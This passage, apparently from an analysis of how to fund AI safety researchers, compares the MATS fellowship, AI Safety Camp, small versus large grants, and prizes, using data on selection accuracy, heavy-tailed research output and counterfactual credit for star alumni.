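The averages hardly changed over four cohorts, although MATS moved part of its selection from individual mentors to a central process. MATS concludes that the pool of applicants limits quality more than the selection process does. Alternatively, mentors may compare fellows with the others they know, which would keep the average near 7 even if everyone improved.

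Applications did somewhat better at predicting who would publish. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that, given one fellow who later published and one who didn't, predictions based on their applications ranked the first higher 72 to 78 per cent of the time. In the two latest cohorts, the best predictor was the reviewers' score for the applicant's existing publications. These figures come from groups of 21 to 87 people and are probably too optimistic, because nobody checked them on a new cohort. They also measure whether someone publishes at all, not whether the work is exceptional.

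Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found a similar problem in programmes that train people as both doctors and researchers. Nothing in the applications predicted how students performed or how much research they did later, even when the study compared the top and bottom fifths. Again, the programmes had already admitted all of these students.

The MATS data suggest that applications can identify people who are unlikely to do well, but that ranking people within the strongest fifth is largely guesswork. That is a serious limitation if most of the value comes from a few people in that group.

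### What imperfect selection is worth

Even a weak predictor of researchers' output can be valuable when that output varies enormously. Suppose a programme admits 5 per cent of its applicants, about the same share as MATS, and applicants' later output follows a log-normal distribution. The next table shows how much those admitted would produce, compared with the average applicant. The first column is the share of the variation in output (on a logarithmic scale) that the application explains.

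| Variation explained | If the best 5 per cent of applicants produce 26 per cent of the output | If the best 5 per cent produce 64 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times the average | 1 times the average |
| 8 per cent | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 34 per cent | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| All | 5.2 | 12.8 |

The figures of 8 and 34 per cent are the lowest and highest from MATS, and using them here assumes that mentors' ratings measure research output. The true values could be lower. They could also be higher, because MATS had already screened out its weakest applicants.

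A MATS fellow costs about 80 times as much as a participant in AI Safety Camp. Suppose both programmes draw on the same applicants, the camp accepts them at random, and the fellowship lets people start their research a year sooner, while the camp saves them a month. The fellowship then does 12 times as much for each person. To match the camp per dollar, its fellows would need to be 80 ÷ 12, or about 6.7, times as productive as the average applicant. The highest multiple in the table that MATS's data support is 6.3, so the camp would be slightly more cost-effective.

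If the camp saves only two weeks, the fellowship needs fellows about three times as productive to match it. The fellowship would then beat the camp comfortably with both the heavier tail and the better signal, lose narrowly with only one of them, and lose clearly with neither. With no signal at all, it would lose under either assumption about the camp.

A selective fellowship therefore makes sense only if applicants differ greatly and the funder can tell to some extent who will do well. If good people are hard to spot, a funder should prefer cheap programmes that let many people try. The camp can also help funders spot them, because 130 hours of someone's work reveals more than an application form. Arb Research lists this information for later funders as a possible benefit of the camp, but didn't try to measure it.

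### Many small grants or a few large ones?

A funder with $4 million could make 100 grants of $40,000 or ten of $400,000. If it chooses people at random, making 100 grants gives it a 63 per cent chance of including someone from the top 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for ten grants. The large grants can still be better if the additional money makes a strong researcher much more productive.

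Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, tested this on 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology. They fitted the relationship between a researcher's funding F and impact I to the formula:

I = constant × Fᵇ

If b is above 1, doubling a researcher's grant more than doubles their impact, so a few large grants achieve more in total than many small ones; the reverse is true if b is below 1. When impact was measured by number of papers, b was about 0.4 in biology and ecology and 0.84 in chemistry. At 0.4, doubling one researcher's grant yields about 32 per cent more papers, whereas giving a second researcher the same grant doubles the number.

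Most of the other values were also below 1. The main exception, 1.14 for citations in chemistry, was too uncertain to distinguish from 1. Funding explained at most 28 per cent of the differences between researchers.

Small grants also did well when judged by exceptional work rather than the number of papers. A researcher with twice the average grant could expect their best paper to get 58 per cent more citations than the best paper of a researcher with an average grant. But it would get 14 per cent fewer citations than the better of the best papers from two researchers with average grants. Two small grants also produced 20 per cent more high-impact papers than one large grant.

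Fortin and Currie also found that researchers whose grants grew did not become more productive on average. Researchers' earlier impact best predicted their later impact, however their funding changed. This supports choosing researchers by their record, but not giving the best ones ever larger grants.

The result only partly applies to AI safety. The Canadian grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, while an individual AI safety grant often covers the researcher's living expenses. Splitting such a grant between two people might force both to take other jobs. There is also a reasonable case for concentrating funding. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that small groups may not allow the exchanges that lead to breakthroughs, and that some science needs expensive shared equipment. A large computing cluster is one example.

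A sensible rule would be to give each person enough to work full-time with the computing power they need, and to spend any remaining money on funding more people rather than on larger grants. But making 100 grants takes far more staff time than making ten, so a funder that is short of grantmakers may still have to fund fewer people.

### How each mechanism treats exceptional people

A prize avoids some of the guesswork because judges choose after seeing the work. It can also benefit greatly from a heavy tail. At a = 1.5, doubling the number of entries raises the likely value of the best one by almost 60 per cent, if the extra entries are as good as the others.

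But a fixed purse pays the best results too little. A $50,000 first prize is a quarter of the value of a result worth $200,000, and a four-hundredth of the value of one worth $20 million. This affects what people choose to work on. Suppose an entrant could try either of two projects, and that any success would win the prize:

| | Safe project | Ambitious project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50 per cent | 5 per cent |
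| Value if it succeeds | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Average value to the field | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Average prize money for the entrant | $25,000 | $2,500 |

The ambitious project is worth ten times as much to the field but pays the entrant a tenth as much. Larger awards for better results, which ARC offered in its contest, would help, but here the funder would have to pay ten times as much for the ambitious project to make the two equally attractive. Judges would also need to recognise its value by the deadline, whereas Sinatra and colleagues counted the citations a paper received over ten years.

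A fellowship also pays everyone about the same, but it pays before anyone knows the result, so a fellow can try an ambitious project without risking the stipend. A fellow who needs a publication to get the next job may still choose a safer project, especially in a programme that lasts only 12 weeks.

Camps are open to people whom a selective programme would miss, but a few months of part-time work may do little for someone exceptional. The main benefit to such a person may be getting noticed. An individual grantmaker can start with a small grant and offer several years of support if the work goes well. This approach suits exceptional people better than a programme with the same terms for everyone, as long as someone reviews the results before the money runs out.

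### Who gets the credit for a star?

When a few researchers produce most of the value, one exceptional researcher could be worth more than everything a programme has ever spent. But a programme's most successful alumni are not enough to show that it was worth funding, because the most able people would often have succeeded without it.

Arb Research gives the possible example of Michael Pokorny, who was a software engineer at Google before he attended AI Safety Camp and later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Arb thinks the camp probably played a smaller part in his career than in the careers Arb counted as changed. Judging the camp by a list of impressive alumni would give it as much credit for him as for someone who had never considered the field before.

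Suppose a fellowship has 100 fellows, and one of them produces 100 units of research while the others produce one unit each. The top fellow accounts for just over half of the total of 199 units. Without the fellowship, the top fellow would have produced 95 units and the others half a unit each. The fellowship therefore added five units through the top fellow and 49.5 through everyone else, so the top fellow accounts for less than a tenth of the benefit.

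The answer reverses if there was a good chance that the star would have done something else without the fellowship. If that chance was 50 per cent and the fellowship had no other effect on the star's work, it added an expected 50 units through the star, slightly more than through the other 99 fellows combined. The evaluation then depends largely on a judgement about what the star would have done, which surveying the other fellows cannot improve.

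This also creates a problem for selective programmes, because the easier it is to see that an applicant is exceptional, the more likely a university, a company or another fellowship is to see it too. A programme that relies on these signs of talent will therefore tend to choose the people who need it least. A fellowship adds most when it finds exceptional people whom others have overlooked, but publication records, which predict success best, are unlikely to reveal many of them.
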